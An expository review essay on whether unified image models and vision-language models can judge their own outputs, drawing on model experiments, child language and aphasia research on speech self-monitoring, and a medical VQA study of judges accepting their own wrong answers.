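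When BAGEL wrote out its reasoning before drawing, its overall score rose from 6% to 44%. Most of the gain came on prompts that gave the person's name and asked for a portrait or a favourite fruit or flower, where the score rose from 10% to 63%. On prompts that described the traits and asked for the person, it rose only from 0% to 15%. Language models have a similar weakness in text. After learning that A is B, they often can't answer that B is A.

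Reasoning produced the same effect on tasks that needed no new facts. Niu and colleagues gave BAGEL arithmetic prompts of the kind described earlier, along with prompts that used a code. For example, BAGEL was told that A stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat, then asked to draw the animal that A stands for. It averaged about 3% when it drew directly from the prompt and 51% when it reasoned in writing first. The understanding half could often solve the problem, but its solution affected the picture only when the model wrote it out. This favours revision loops in which the judge writes down what is wrong, because a model that knows its picture has a fault won't necessarily draw a better one unless it states the fault.

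Niu and colleagues also tried to make the written reasoning unnecessary. They had BAGEL reason, draw and judge the result, and then trained it to draw the accepted pictures directly from the prompts. On arithmetic, its average score without reasoning rose from about 6% to between 18% and 24%, depending on the difficulty of the training prompts. With the hardest prompts, it scored 23% when trained on only the accepted pictures and 16% when trained on all of them. Filtering by BAGEL's verdicts therefore seems to account for about 7 of the 17 points gained, and training on pictures it drew after reasoning for the other 10.

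The same method failed on the harder codes. Each puzzle offered two possible objects, and BAGEL learned to draw the same one whichever the prompt asked for, which is right half the time. One round of training on two-step codes lowered its score on them with written reasoning from 57% to 18%. A more accurate judge might not have prevented this, because a model can learn a bad shortcut from pictures that are all correct. Starting with one-step codes and moving gradually to harder ones worked much better.

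### Shared and separate weights

These experiments taught something to the model's understanding half and checked whether it showed up in the pictures the model generated. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, September 2026) trained both halves together and tested whether each helped the other. The study started each model from the same small language model, with no pretrained image encoder, so that any skill with images had to come from the study's own training.

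Wu and colleagues trained models with three designs. The first uses a single set of weights for text, input images and the images being generated. The second keeps the pretrained weights for text and uses a new set for all images. The third uses new weights only for the images being generated, much as BAGEL does. For each of the first two designs, they trained one model only to understand images, one only to generate them, and one to do both. They trained the third design only on both tasks together.

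Each pair of numbers in the table compares training on one task with training on both. The first column of scores covers questions that depend on visual and spatial detail. GenEval2, a successor to GenEval, tests whether images match their prompts, and HPSv3 predicts how much people would like the images.

| Design | Visual questions | GenEval2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights for everything | 60.72 → 61.77 | 51.16 → 51.03 | 7.05 → 5.92 |
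| Separate weights for all images | 59.54 → 57.49 | 57.55 → 63.47 | 7.72 → 7.97 |
| Separate weights for generated images only | 62.38 (both tasks) | 63.96 (both tasks) | 7.90 (both tasks) |

Which ability benefited depended on how much of the model's weights were shared. With fully shared weights, learning to generate helped understanding slightly, but learning to understand hurt generation. With separate weights for all images, understanding got worse and generation improved. In the fully shared design, the images mainly became less appealing; how well they matched the prompt hardly changed on GenEval2 and fell by only a point on DPG-Bench, a similar test.

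Wu and colleagues attribute the reversal to which task dominates the weights that process images. Pretrained language weights favour understanding, while new weights that handle only images favour generation. The weaker task still helped in both cases. In the fully shared model, training on generation made the internal features of images better for identifying objects, outlining them and estimating depth. In the model with separate image weights, training on understanding brought the features of generated images closer to those of the matching text.

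The third design scored well on both tasks, so combining them may not inherently cause the conflict. But it also received extra training on reconstructing images, and without versions trained on only one task, we can't tell from its scores how much each task helped the other.

The results for the fully shared design fit Han and colleagues' finding that training Janus-Pro on generation slightly improved its understanding. They also suggest that the same training might affect a model with another design differently. But none of these benchmarks measured how well a model judges its own pictures. Sharing weights could improve a model's vision while also making its judge repeat more of the generator's mistakes.

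The two tasks helped each other more clearly when they relied on the same knowledge. Using the third design, Wu and colleagues trained a model to write code describing drawings and to draw pictures from such code. Training on both tasks instead of one raised the score for writing code from 80.64 to 81.70 and the score for drawing from 80.21 to 86.52. Training on related tasks about three-dimensional space also helped in both directions.

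A geometry experiment tested whether drawing itself improved accuracy. Practice at drawing and editing diagrams raised a model's accuracy on one set of geometry problems from 59.90% to 65.39%. Practice at describing the same diagrams in writing instead raised it to 63.56%. Much of the gain therefore came from the extra material rather than from drawing. On a second set of geometry problems, written description helped slightly more than drawing, but drawing helped more on two broader mathematics tests.

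If abilities carry over because they rely on shared knowledge, training a model to draw exact numbers of objects should also help it count them. Better counting would make the model a better judge of its own pictures only if it didn't also learn to make the same mistakes in counting as in drawing.

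## Speaking and understanding in people

The expectation that a model will understand images before it can make them resembles the common view that people understand language before they can speak it. Research on children supports this view for some parts of language and contradicts it for others. Research on speech errors also shows that people who understand others well can still miss their own mistakes.

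The usual evidence that understanding comes first is early vocabulary. Infants typically understand dozens of words by the time they can say a few. Children can also hear differences between sounds that they can't yet pronounce. In 1960, Jean Berko and Roger Brown described a boy who called his inflatable plastic fish a "fis". When an adult asked whether it was his "fis", he said no, but when the adult asked whether it was his "fish", he replied, "Yes, my fis."

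The boy knew the right sound but probably couldn't yet coordinate the muscles to make it. Han and colleagues hope for something similar in a unified model, where the understanding half would reject the generating half's mistakes. But the boy rejected the wrong word only when an adult said it, and he kept using it himself. The story shows that he could judge other people's pronunciation, but it doesn't show that he noticed the fault in his own.

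### Children who speak better than they understand

Children can be better at using word order when they speak than at understanding it. In 1975, Chapman and Miller tested 15 English-speaking children aged 20 to 32 months. In one task, the children watched an experimenter act out an event with toys, such as a boy doll hitting a girl doll, and described it. In the other, they heard a sentence and acted it out.

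In *Asymmetries in Language Use Reveal Asymmetries in the Grammar*, Hendriks, de Hoop and Lamers use this experiment to argue that speaking can come before understanding. When both dolls were animate, the children used the correct order in 83.7% of their descriptions, including short ones such as "hit girl". They followed the word order in only 66.5% of the sentences they acted out. After hearing "The boy is hitting the girl", they often made the girl doll hit the boy doll.

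Hendriks and colleagues explain the gap with Optimality Theory, which treats grammar as a set of ranked constraints. When two constraints conflict, the stronger one wins. A speaker starts with a meaning and looks for the form that satisfies the constraints best, while a listener starts with a form and looks for the best meaning. Two constraints matter here:

- Word order: the subject comes before the object.
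- Animacy: the subject is more animate than the object.

In adult English, word order is a stronger constraint than animacy. The account supposes that young children rank animacy higher. A child with this ranking who hears "The car is hitting the boy" would take it to mean that the boy is hitting the car, because that meaning violates only the weaker word-order constraint, while the correct meaning violates the animacy constraint.

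Suppose the same child sees a car hit a boy and wants to describe it. Who hit whom is already fixed, so every possible sentence violates the animacy constraint equally. Only word order distinguishes them, and the child puts the car first, as an adult would. The child's incorrect ranking of the constraints therefore causes mistakes only in listening.

The table compares this account with how often Chapman and Miller's children acted out each kind of sentence correctly.

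| Sentence | What the ranking predicts | Acted out correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The girl is hitting the car | Correct meaning | 93.8% |
| The boy is hitting the girl | Correct meaning | 66.5% |
| The car is hitting the boat | Correct meaning | 65.2% |
| The car is hitting the boy | Reversed meaning | 50.1% |

The account correctly predicts which sentences are easiest and hardest, but not how often children get them right. A child who followed the ranking strictly would always reverse the last sentence and never reverse the middle two. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that other cues, such as what the toys look like, also affect which noun seems more prominent. Children who weighed word order against animacy, without a fixed ranking, might produce similar numbers.

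### The same rules in two directions

Pronouns show more clearly how the same knowledge can be enough for speaking but not for listening. English- and Dutch-speaking children up to about six often accept "Bert washed him" as a description of Bert washing himself. But when they describe the same scene themselves, they usually say "himself", as adults do.

Petra Hendriks and Jennifer Spenader explained this with two constraints. The stronger requires "himself" to refer to the subject of its own clause, and the weaker favors "himself" over "him". The table shows the four cases, with Ernie as the only other person in the scene.

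| Task | Starting point | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | Bert washed Bert | "Himself" satisfies both constraints; "him" violates the weaker one | "Himself" |
| Speaking | Bert washed Ernie | "Himself" violates the stronger constraint; "him" violates only the weaker one | "Him" |
| Listening | "Bert washed himself" | Only Bert satisfies the stronger constraint | Bert |
| Listening | "Bert washed him" | Both meanings violate the weaker constraint equally | A tie |

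A child who hears "him" can only guess, because neither constraint favours Ernie over Bert. An adult decides between them by considering what else the speaker could have said. A speaker who meant that Bert washed himself would have said "himself", so "him" must mean Ernie. On this account, the child knows the same rules as the adult but doesn't yet reliably consider what else the speaker could have said.

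A system can therefore be better in one direction than the other even if both use all the same relevant knowledge. A judge of images may also need the extra step that adults take. A picture of four kites contains three kites, so a judge who reads the prompt "three kites" loosely could accept it. The judge can reject it by reasoning that someone who wanted four would have asked for four.

### Whether the tests create the gap

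Some researchers doubt that children really speak better than they understand. Bates and colleagues argued in 1995 that acting out a sentence with toys is demanding enough to hide what children know. They also argued that speech can make children seem more advanced than they are, because they may be repeating memorised phrases.

Experiments that record where children look give some support to the first argument. Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff showed 17-month-olds two videos side by side and asked, "Where is Cookie Monster washing Big Bird?" The children looked more at the video that matched the question. Children of that age rarely produce full sentences, so understanding seems to come before speaking when the test is undemanding and there is no conflicting cue.

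*Production before comprehension in the emergence of transitive constructions* (Cannizzaro and Hendriks, 2020) tested speaking and understanding in the same Dutch children, 15 of them about two years old and 17 about three. The children heard sentences such as "The car is pushing the cow" and pointed to one of two animated pictures. In another task, they only watched the pictures while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze. To test speaking, the researchers asked the children to tell a hand puppet, whose eyes were closed, what was happening in a picture.

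When a child gave usable answers to the same item in both the pointing and speaking tasks, the two-year-olds chose the right picture 61.8% of the time and used the right word order 80.9% of the time. The three-year-olds scored 70.9% and 92.7%.

Difficulty with pointing doesn't seem to explain the children's poor understanding, because on average at most about 60% of their looks went to the right picture in the three seconds after they heard the subject of the sentence. Adults reached almost 80%, but they were choosing a picture while the children only watched, and the three-year-olds may have been bored. Memorised phrases can't easily explain the children's speech either, since few children will have memorised "The bus is pushing the car".

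Other results fit Hendriks's account less well. Under that account, animacy shouldn't affect speech, but the two-year-olds used the right order in at least 90% of sentences with animate subjects and no more than 73% of those with inanimate ones. Cannizzaro and Hendriks suggest that the names of animate things come to mind more easily. When both nouns were animals, the two-year-olds chose the right picture only 40% of the time, although the animacy constraint gave them no reason to reverse the meaning. The speech results for this age group come from five children, because the other ten gave too few usable descriptions.

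The gap therefore seems real for three-year-olds, but its cause is less certain. The gap almost disappears in adults, who chose the right picture 97% of the time and always used the right order. The Generative AI Paradox can still use adults as its human baseline, but it can't justify that choice by claiming that understanding always comes first in people.

### How speakers catch their own errors

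Adults make slips of the tongue even in languages they understand well. According to the perceptual loop theory, which the psychologist Willem Levelt proposed in the 1980s, they catch these slips by listening to themselves with the same system they use to understand other people, and comparing what they hear with what they meant to say.

The theory has an outer loop, which checks speech the speaker can hear, and an inner loop, which checks words the speaker has planned but not yet said. In one of Levelt's examples, someone describing a route says "to the ye- to the orange node". According to the theory, the speaker understood the planned word as "yellow", noticed that the node was orange, and stopped partway through the word.

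There is good evidence that people check their speech before they hear it. Roelofs points out in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* (2020) that speakers sometimes stop within 100 to 150 milliseconds of an error, which is too soon for them to have heard it. They also detect errors when loud noise masks their voices. In an experiment by Motley and colleagues, people made fewer slips when swapping two sounds would have produced a taboo word. Even when they avoided the slip, their skin showed signs of emotional arousal, which suggests they had detected the word and suppressed it.

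Nozari, Dell and Schwartz offered a different explanation of these early checks in 2011. In their model, a picture of a cat activates features such as "feline" and "animal", which activate the words "cat" and, more weakly, "dog". "Cat" then activates its sounds. The monitor doesn't interpret anything. It measures conflict, which is high when the two most active words or sounds have similar levels of activation:

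conflict is high when (highest activation − second-highest activation) is small

If "cat" has an activation of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, there is little conflict, but if both have 0.3, conflict is high and an error is likely. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* (Nozari, 2020) compares the monitor to a smoke detector, which can warn of a fire without knowing what a fire is.

Both kinds of check have counterparts in language models. A model that reads and judges its finished answer is doing something like Levelt's outer loop. The probability the model assigned to its answer while producing it is more like a conflict signal. Neither check was consistently better in Phalod's tests.

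A conflict signal is also seriously limited as a guide to revision. Lind and Hartsuiker (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speech Production*, point out that it shows only that an error is likely, not what went wrong, and perhaps not even which word was wrong. The perceptual loop provides more information but takes longer.

The inner loop has little time to catch an error before the word is spoken. Pickering and Garrod (2014), in *Self-, other-, and joint monitoring using forward models*, cite an estimate that a planned word reaches the mouth in about 145 milliseconds. Recognising a word takes at least that long, and the speaker would still have to compare its meaning with the intended one and stop. A speaker could gain time by planning words well in advance. Faster speech should then leave less time for corrections, but people correct themselves more quickly when they speak faster.

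Pickering and Garrod propose that speakers instead predict the meaning, grammar and sound of what they are about to say, then compare each prediction with the utterance as they form it. In Levelt's example, the speaker expects the first sound of "orange", which doesn't match the first sound of "yellow". This comparison is faster than interpreting the whole word because the prediction and the utterance are already in the same form.

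### What aphasia separates

Aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage, offers a way to test these theories. If people catch their errors by understanding their own speech, those who have lost the ability to understand speech should miss more errors. People with Wernicke's aphasia, who speak fluently but understand poorly, are less aware of their language problems than people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting but whose understanding is better. Nozari replies that people with Wernicke's aphasia also have more disordered speech, including invented words that don't resemble the intended ones, so poor understanding may not be the cause of their lower awareness.

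Individual cases show that either comprehension or self-monitoring can be more impaired than the other. One patient could no longer recognise familiar melodies or animal sounds but still caught many of her own speech errors. Another understood speech well but monitored his own badly, and therapy improved his monitoring without improving his ability to name things.

Group studies give mixed results. Nozari, Dell and Schwartz found no correlation between understanding and error detection. Roelofs notes that *Anosognosia and Self-Correction in Aphasia* (Dean et al.) did find a correlation among 48 patients.

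In *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors*, Mandal, Fama and colleagues (2020) studied 64 people with aphasia after a stroke. The participants named pictures, and the researchers counted an error as detected if the speaker rejected the answer or tried to correct it. On average, the participants matched 92% of spoken words to the right pictures but detected only 40% of their own errors. They may have noticed more, because the researchers hadn't asked them to report mistakes.

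The type of error mattered too. People who did better at matching words to pictures caught more errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", with a correlation of 0.52. For errors of sound, the correlation was only 0.24 and not statistically significant. Fluency and scores on tests of mental control better predicted who caught errors of sound. Scores on a sentence comprehension test didn't predict who caught either type, but most participants scored so highly that the test could hardly have separated good monitors from bad ones.

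Mandal and colleagues conclude that detecting different errors requires different abilities, which fits parts of both theories. Their conclusion also suggests that a single score for understanding poorly predicts which errors a judge will catch. A unified model could judge colour well but number poorly, as Janus-Pro seems to.

### The exchange between Roelofs and Nozari

In 2020, Roelofs and Nozari debated what these findings mean for the perceptual loop. Roelofs defends a version in which monitoring requires both comprehension and a separate comparison between what the speaker planned and what the comprehension system received. In this version, good comprehension is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for good self-monitoring. Damage to the comparison could leave someone with good understanding and poor monitoring. Someone with damaged hearing could understand speech poorly and still monitor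 their own well, because planned words reach the comprehension system without having to be heard.

Nozari objects that this version gives up the appeal of Levelt's theory, a single conscious process for judging both one's own speech and other people's. She also argues that comparing production with comprehension requires a separate representation for each. People seem to have both for sounds, since moving the mouth is different from hearing the result, but she knows of no evidence that they have two separate sets of words. A conflict monitor avoids this problem because it doesn't compare a word with anything outside the production system.

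In his rejoinder *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, Roelofs (2020) answers that the use of the comprehension system defines the theory, whether or not the process is conscious. He also points out that Levelt's theory already included a comparison with the intended message.

Nozari and Roelofs also disagree about the evidence from patients. In the study by Nozari, Dell and Schwartz, patients with weaker connections between meanings and words missed more of their errors of meaning, and those with weaker connections between words and sounds missed more of their errors of sound. Roelofs objects that the patients may have caught their errors by hearing them, since they typically said the wrong word aloud before rejecting it. Nozari replies that a monitor with access only to the finished word would not produce such a specific pattern.

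Her reply is somewhat convincing. Another weakness of Roelofs's version of the theory is that almost any combination of good and poor scores will fit it if damage to either comprehension or comparison can explain a patient's results. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure the comparison separately.

This is easier to measure in a unified model. BAGEL could often name the colours in its own faulty images, but it also approved images with obvious errors. Its weakness may therefore be in comparing the image with the request, which a better image encoder would not necessarily fix.

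Roelofs and Nozari also disagree about whether speakers could use an inner loop while talking. The comprehension system would then have to process the planned word and the sound of the word just spoken at almost the same time. In one experiment, people could search a planned word for a particular sound while counting aloud, but counting slowed their detection of a word's first sound by an average of 62 milliseconds. Roelofs takes this as evidence that people can do both at once, Nozari takes it as evidence that speaking interferes with listening, and the result supports both claims.

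### What brain responses add

Within a fraction of a second of making an error, people show a change in the brain's electrical activity called the error-related negativity. It appears whether or not the task involves language. Nozari has argued that such a general signal is unlikely to come from the language comprehension system. Roelofs answers that a monitor specific to language could detect the error and activate a general control system, which would then produce the signal.

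The stronger argument against Levelt's original theory is that people can correct errors without being aware of them, whereas he considered awareness necessary for correction. In typing experiments by Nozari's group, people were unaware of 10 to 20% of the errors they corrected. The brain response also appeared for errors they hadn't noticed, while a later response appeared only for those they had. Roelofs cites a review that links the size of the first response to awareness, but this link doesn't mean that awareness is necessary.

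The evidence for conflict is no clearer. Burle and colleagues found that the brain response became smaller as conflict increased, the opposite of what the theory seems to predict. Nozari replies that they used a poor measure, which multiplies the activations of two competing responses. A pair at 0.3 and 0.3 gives 0.09, and so does a pair at 0.9 and 0.1, so the measure can't tell high conflict from low. She also concedes that researchers don't yet understand these brain signals well enough in speech to choose between theories.

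Researchers also disagree about what brain scans show. Gauvin and colleagues asked people to say tongue twisters, or listen to someone else say them, and report any errors. Errors in both conditions activated frontal areas involved in control. Nozari reports that speakers' errors reduced activity in an area that processes speech sounds, while Roelofs points to published results showing both increases and decreases there. Lind and Hartsuiker see little consensus in the field. In their view, Roelofs favours one mechanism that explains as much as possible, while Nozari favours several mechanisms suited to different levels of speech.

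### Hearing a word one did not say

Researchers also study monitoring by changing what speakers hear. As people read words aloud, Tourville and colleagues altered the sound of their voices in their ears, shifting one of the frequencies that distinguish vowels. The speakers began to compensate by shifting their speech in the opposite direction, in some cases within about 100 milliseconds. Pickering and Garrod argue that such a fast response requires a prediction of how the word should sound. But the experiment shows only that people correct the sound of their speech, not how they know which word they have said.

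Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, tested this by replacing whole words. Their 78 Swedish-speaking participants wore sound-isolating headsets and named the colour in which each word was displayed, ignoring the colour the word named. The researchers secretly recorded them saying "grå" (grey) and "grön" (green). On four later trials, participants said one of these words but heard their own recorded voice saying the other. The screen then showed the question "What did you say?"

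When the recording was within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the ideal timing, participants detected 32% of the substitutions, including cases in which they were only vaguely confused or said they had noticed something odd only after the researchers explained the trick. They treated the inserted word as their own in 85% of all undetected substitutions. Some repeated the word they had heard, and others corrected themselves even though they had given the right answer.

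In self-verification terms, these corrections are false rejections. The participants had said the right word but judged it from false evidence about what they had said. They could also have relied on the feeling of their own mouths and their memory of the colour on the screen, but what they heard outweighed both. Lind and colleagues conclude that people learn what they have said partly by listening to it, and that any inner check either is unavailable during speech or can be overruled.

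Meekings and colleagues recounted the results and put the detection rate at 73%. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, replied that the recount included trials in which participants had discovered the trick and were looking for it. But leaving out those trials creates the opposite bias, because a participant who noticed the first substitution contributes one trial, while one who never noticed contributes up to four. The fairest figure is probably the 38% that Lind and colleagues report for each participant's first substitution, although about half of those substitutions were badly timed.

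The experiment used two words that sound alike in Swedish and a task with very short answers, so the rate in conversation could be quite different. Lind and colleagues argue that detection should be harder in conversation, which seldom offers a correct answer to check against. But a wrong word that made no sense in context might be much easier to notice. In the experiment, a substantial share of people accepted a word they hadn't said as their own, even though they understood both words.

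### Unified models and conduction aphasia

*UniCorn* compares unified models to people with conduction aphasia, who usually speak fluently and understand fairly well but mix up the sounds of words, especially when they try to repeat something. The comparison captures the broad pattern of good understanding with faulty output.

Patients and models fail in different ways. A patient who says "ajglu" for "igloo" has usually chosen the right word but failed to assemble its sounds, whereas a model that draws four kites when asked for three may draw each kite perfectly and still get the content wrong. Brain damage also disrupts an ability the patient once had, while a model may never have learned to draw the right number of objects. More training could therefore help a model in a way that has no close parallel in therapy.

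The largest difference is in error detection. Roelofs says that people with conduction aphasia are aware of their errors and typically make several attempts to correct them. Show-o and Janus-Pro approved nearly all of their wrong images on some GenEval tasks. On these tasks, the models are more like the patient who understood other people well but monitored his own speech badly. The conduction aphasia label fits better where a model rejects its wrong images, as Janus-Pro often does with colours.

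People with conduction aphasia are typically aware of their speech errors, but they still can't judge their own speech reliably. Nozari cites a patient who tried to say "igloo", produced a series of near misses, said the word correctly, and then kept trying. She reports that such patents often fail to recognise the target when they reach it. A unified model with the same problem would reject many of its bad images, but in a revision loop it would also edit good ones. It would need an external judge to decide when to stop.

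## What happens when a model re-examines its own visual answers

Most of the evidence that a checker repeats its generator's errors comes from text. The most direct test of the shared-error view, in *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), instead uses visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. It compares how models treat their own wrong answers with how they treat other models'.

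The study covers six small open vision-language models, three general (Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-Multimodal) and three specialised in medicine (MedGemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision). The models answered questions about five sets of medical images, such as which organ an image shows or which side a finding is on. In a new session, each model then saw the image, the question and its own answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. A separate language model determined which answers were correct by comparing them with reference answers, and a human expert agreed with 98 of 100 of its decisions.

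On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The paper's breakdown by model implies that they accepted about 81% of their right answers, so a right answer was only about ten percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one. If 41% of a model's answers were right, roughly the average in one of the study's samples, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise that share to about 44.5%.

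### Its own errors and other models' errors

A judge that accepts nearly everything will accept its own errors too, without favouring them. To separate the two, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every wrong answer, 20,394 in total, with the author hidden. They then fitted a statistical model that allows for how lenient each judge is and how acceptable each author's errors are to judges in general. The remaining effect of judging one's own error is an odds ratio:

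odds = a / (1 − a)

odds ratio = odds of accepting its own wrong answer / odds of accepting another model's

Here *a* is the chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer. All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a judge accepts 30% of other models' errors, the odds of acceptance are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises the odds to 0.99, so the judge accepts about 50% of its own errors. A ratio of 8.53 raises them to 3.66, or about 79%.

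| Judge | Own wrong answers accepted | Odds ratio | Own errors passed, if it passed 30% of others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 66.8% | 2.32 | 50% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46.4% | 2.37 | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5% | 3.17 | 58% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 91.9% | 4.36 | 65% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.9% | 5.38 | 70% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77.4% | 8.53 | 79% |

The last column is only an illustration, because the same ratio adds fewer percentage points when a judge is already lenient. If a judge passed 70% of other models' errors, the two extreme ratios would raise that to 84% and 95%.

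A model might favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, judges accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right ones. The 7.1-point difference is statistically significant, so a general preference for their own answers doesn't explain the whole effect. But the difference comes mostly from Gemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision. Qwen and MedGemma favoured their own answers over other models' by about the same amount whether the answers were right or wrong, and Phi-4 did so more when they were right.

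Much of this pattern would also appear if judges had no bias toward their own answers and simply solved each question again. Such a judge would tend to agree with itself whether it was right or wrong. It would also reject many of the other models' errors, because some of those are on questions it can answer correctly, whereas its own errors are all on questions it got wrong. The statistical model allows each judge to be more lenient on some questions than on others, which should remove part of this difference but perhaps not all of it. A stricter test would use only questions that both the judge and the other model got wrong, and compare how the judge treats the two wrong answers.

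The judge is weakest on the questions where the generator has already failed, as the shared-error view predicts. For anyone deciding whether to rely on a self-check, this pattern matters more than its exact cause.

### Looking again and solving again

Two causes seem plausible. The judge may hardly use the image, or the proposed answer may sway it.

To test the first, Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar one from the same dataset and question type, then asked the models for their verdict again. About a third of the acceptances disappeared, so the models did use the image. But right and wrong acceptances survived the swap at almost the same rate, 70.4% and 66.4% respectively. The similar image may sometimes have shown the same finding, which would weaken the test. In another experiment, they marked the relevant region of the image or cropped the image to it. Marking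 made the models stricter with both right and wrong answers. Cropping made them reject even more of the right answers than of the wrong ones, although neither change in how well they told right answers from wrong ones was statistically significant.

Good evidence supports the second cause. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) reports that multimodal judges strongly tend to approve whatever an AI agent has done, across more than 13 model families and tasks that include web browsing and robotics. Jin and colleagues found an extreme case in Phi-4. They separately showed the model two different answers to each of 255 questions, and it accepted both in 73.3% of cases. When the two answers were "yes" and "no", it accepted both for 63 of 68 questions.

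Hiding the answer and having the model solve the question again, to see whether the two answers agree, also failed. In 79.0% of cases in which the first answer was wrong, the second repeated the error or was compatible with it. When Jin and colleagues pooled the cases and marked the new answers, only 8.3% were right. Some repetition is unsurprising because the same model saw the same image and question, but it makes agreement a poor test of correctness. A judge that compared the two answers accepted about 90% of wrong ones, more than a judge that simply looked at the proposed answer.

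The 79.0% figure is also a rough estimate of *s*, the share of errors that the generator and judge share. The formula assumes that the judge always accepts a shared error, but these models rejected 29% of their own wrong answers when shown them. Seeing a proposed answer can sway a judge, but it can also give the judge something specific to check.

A small experiment suggests that the judges also struggle to use evidence they already have. Jin and colleagues asked five models to judge statements about whether a structure in a scan lay left or right of the middle, or above or below it. The models were correct in 48.3% of attempts with no extra help, 44.3% with a true but irrelevant coordinate, and 57.3% with the coordinate that settled the question. The improvement is statistically significant, and Jin and colleagues take it as a sign that relevant evidence matters more than additional information.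 But even with the deciding coordinate in the prompt, the models failed in more than four out of ten attempts.

### Five rounds of checking

A false acceptance does more damage in a revision loop than in a one-off check, because it encourages the model to keep its mistake. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which a model answered, judged its answer in a new session, and then answered again after seeing the verdict and its explanation. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, while the loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%.

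In a matched comparison with 200 questions for each model and dataset, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% over the five rounds, so the loop must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The effect differed between models in a separate run on two of the datasets, where Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell by 17.2 points while HuatuoGPT-Vision's hardly changed.

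### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues designed a fix called MirageCheck, which uses the same model without further training. It rechecks only the answers that the model has accepted. For each one, it asks the model about one visible detail that would show whether the answer is right, instead of asking directly whether it is right.

Suppose a model is asked which lung has a pale patch on a chest X-ray. It answers "left" and then accepts its answer. MirageCheck first has the model answer again in a new session, without seeing its first answer, and this time it answers "right". In the next step, called Contrast, the model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish between them, such as whether the patch is on the same side as the tip of the heart, which normally points to the patient's left.

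In the Measure step, a new session receives the image and this question but neither answer. It reports that the patch is on the opposite side from the tip of the heart. The system saves the observation so that nothing later can change it. Finally, in the Bind step, the model sees the observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which was given first, and picks the one the observation supports. It picks "right", so the system withdraws its acceptance of "left".

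The method never counts the second answer as a vote. If the observer had placed the patch on the same side as the tip of the heart, the answer would have remained "left". The second answer is useful only for showing what to look for, so the method has less information to use when the model repeats its first answer.

MirageCheck lowered the average false acceptance rate from 71.0% to 44.8%, according to the paper's breakdown by model. The best competing method, from *Let's Think in Two Steps*, has the model write down what it expects to find before it judges the answer, and its rate was 14.6 points higher than MirageCheck's. The breakdown by dataset shows a larger fall, from 72.9% to 39.5%, although both breakdowns should average the same 30 combinations of model and dataset. The breakdown by model is safer to rely on because it agrees with the 14.6-point advantage reported in the paper's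 abstract.

MirageCheck can't restore a right answer that the model has rejected, and it also rejects some right answers that the model had accepted. The table shows this loss of right answers on PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on right and on wrong answers, is 50% for a judge that can't tell them apart.

| Method on PMC-VQA | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
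|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 72.5% | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Withdrawing some acceptances at random | 66.3% | 23.1% | 55.3% |
| Withdrawing acceptance if a second answer disagrees | 64.9% | 18.7% | 58.2% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% | 64.2% |

MirageCheck caught about 32 more of every 100 wrong answers than the ordinary self-check did, but it also rejected about 17 more of every 100 right answers. Jin and colleagues say the random control withdrew as many acceptances as MirageCheck, but the control's error rates show that it withdrew far fewer. Random rejection still doesn't explain MirageCheck's improvement, because withdrawing more acceptances at random would only have moved the control's balanced accuracy closer to 50%.

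This trade suits choosing among samples better than a revision loop, which would send more than 30% of right answers for needless changes. In the earlier example, where 41% of the answers were right, the average rates imply that about 50% of the answers MirageCheck accepted would be right, up from 44.5%. It would accept about 53% of all answers instead of 75%.

With MirageCheck, accuracy after five rounds of the loop was 41.3%, almost exactly where it started. The share of initially wrong answers that the judge accepted at least once while they were wrong fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. MirageCheck therefore kept the loop from lowering accuracy but did not make it an effective way to correct answers. On MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, MirageCheck reduced false acceptance from 76.1% to 42.2%, but balanced accuracy went from 52.0% to 51.8%, so the judge had become stricter without getting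 better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Removing any of the three steps worsened results on a subset of pathology questions. Without Contrast, false acceptance rose from 53.0% to 72.4%. Showing the observer the answers, which are normally hidden, raised false acceptance by only 3.0 points.

MirageCheck calls the model about nine times for each answer, so the gain might have come from the extra computation. To test this, Jin and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over nine ordinary self-checks. On the same cases, the vote accepted 76.0% of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 55.8%. This control is weak because the researchers ran the nine checks with the randomness turned off, so their results would be nearly identical.

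### Beyond medical images

Medical questions are a hard test of self-verification. When Jin and colleagues compared five models on samples of medical and general images, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on the medical ones. The six models in the main study are small, at roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the 71.0% figure is a poor estimate for the strongest models of late 2026. The questions cover only what an image shows, and no model had to judge an image it had generated.

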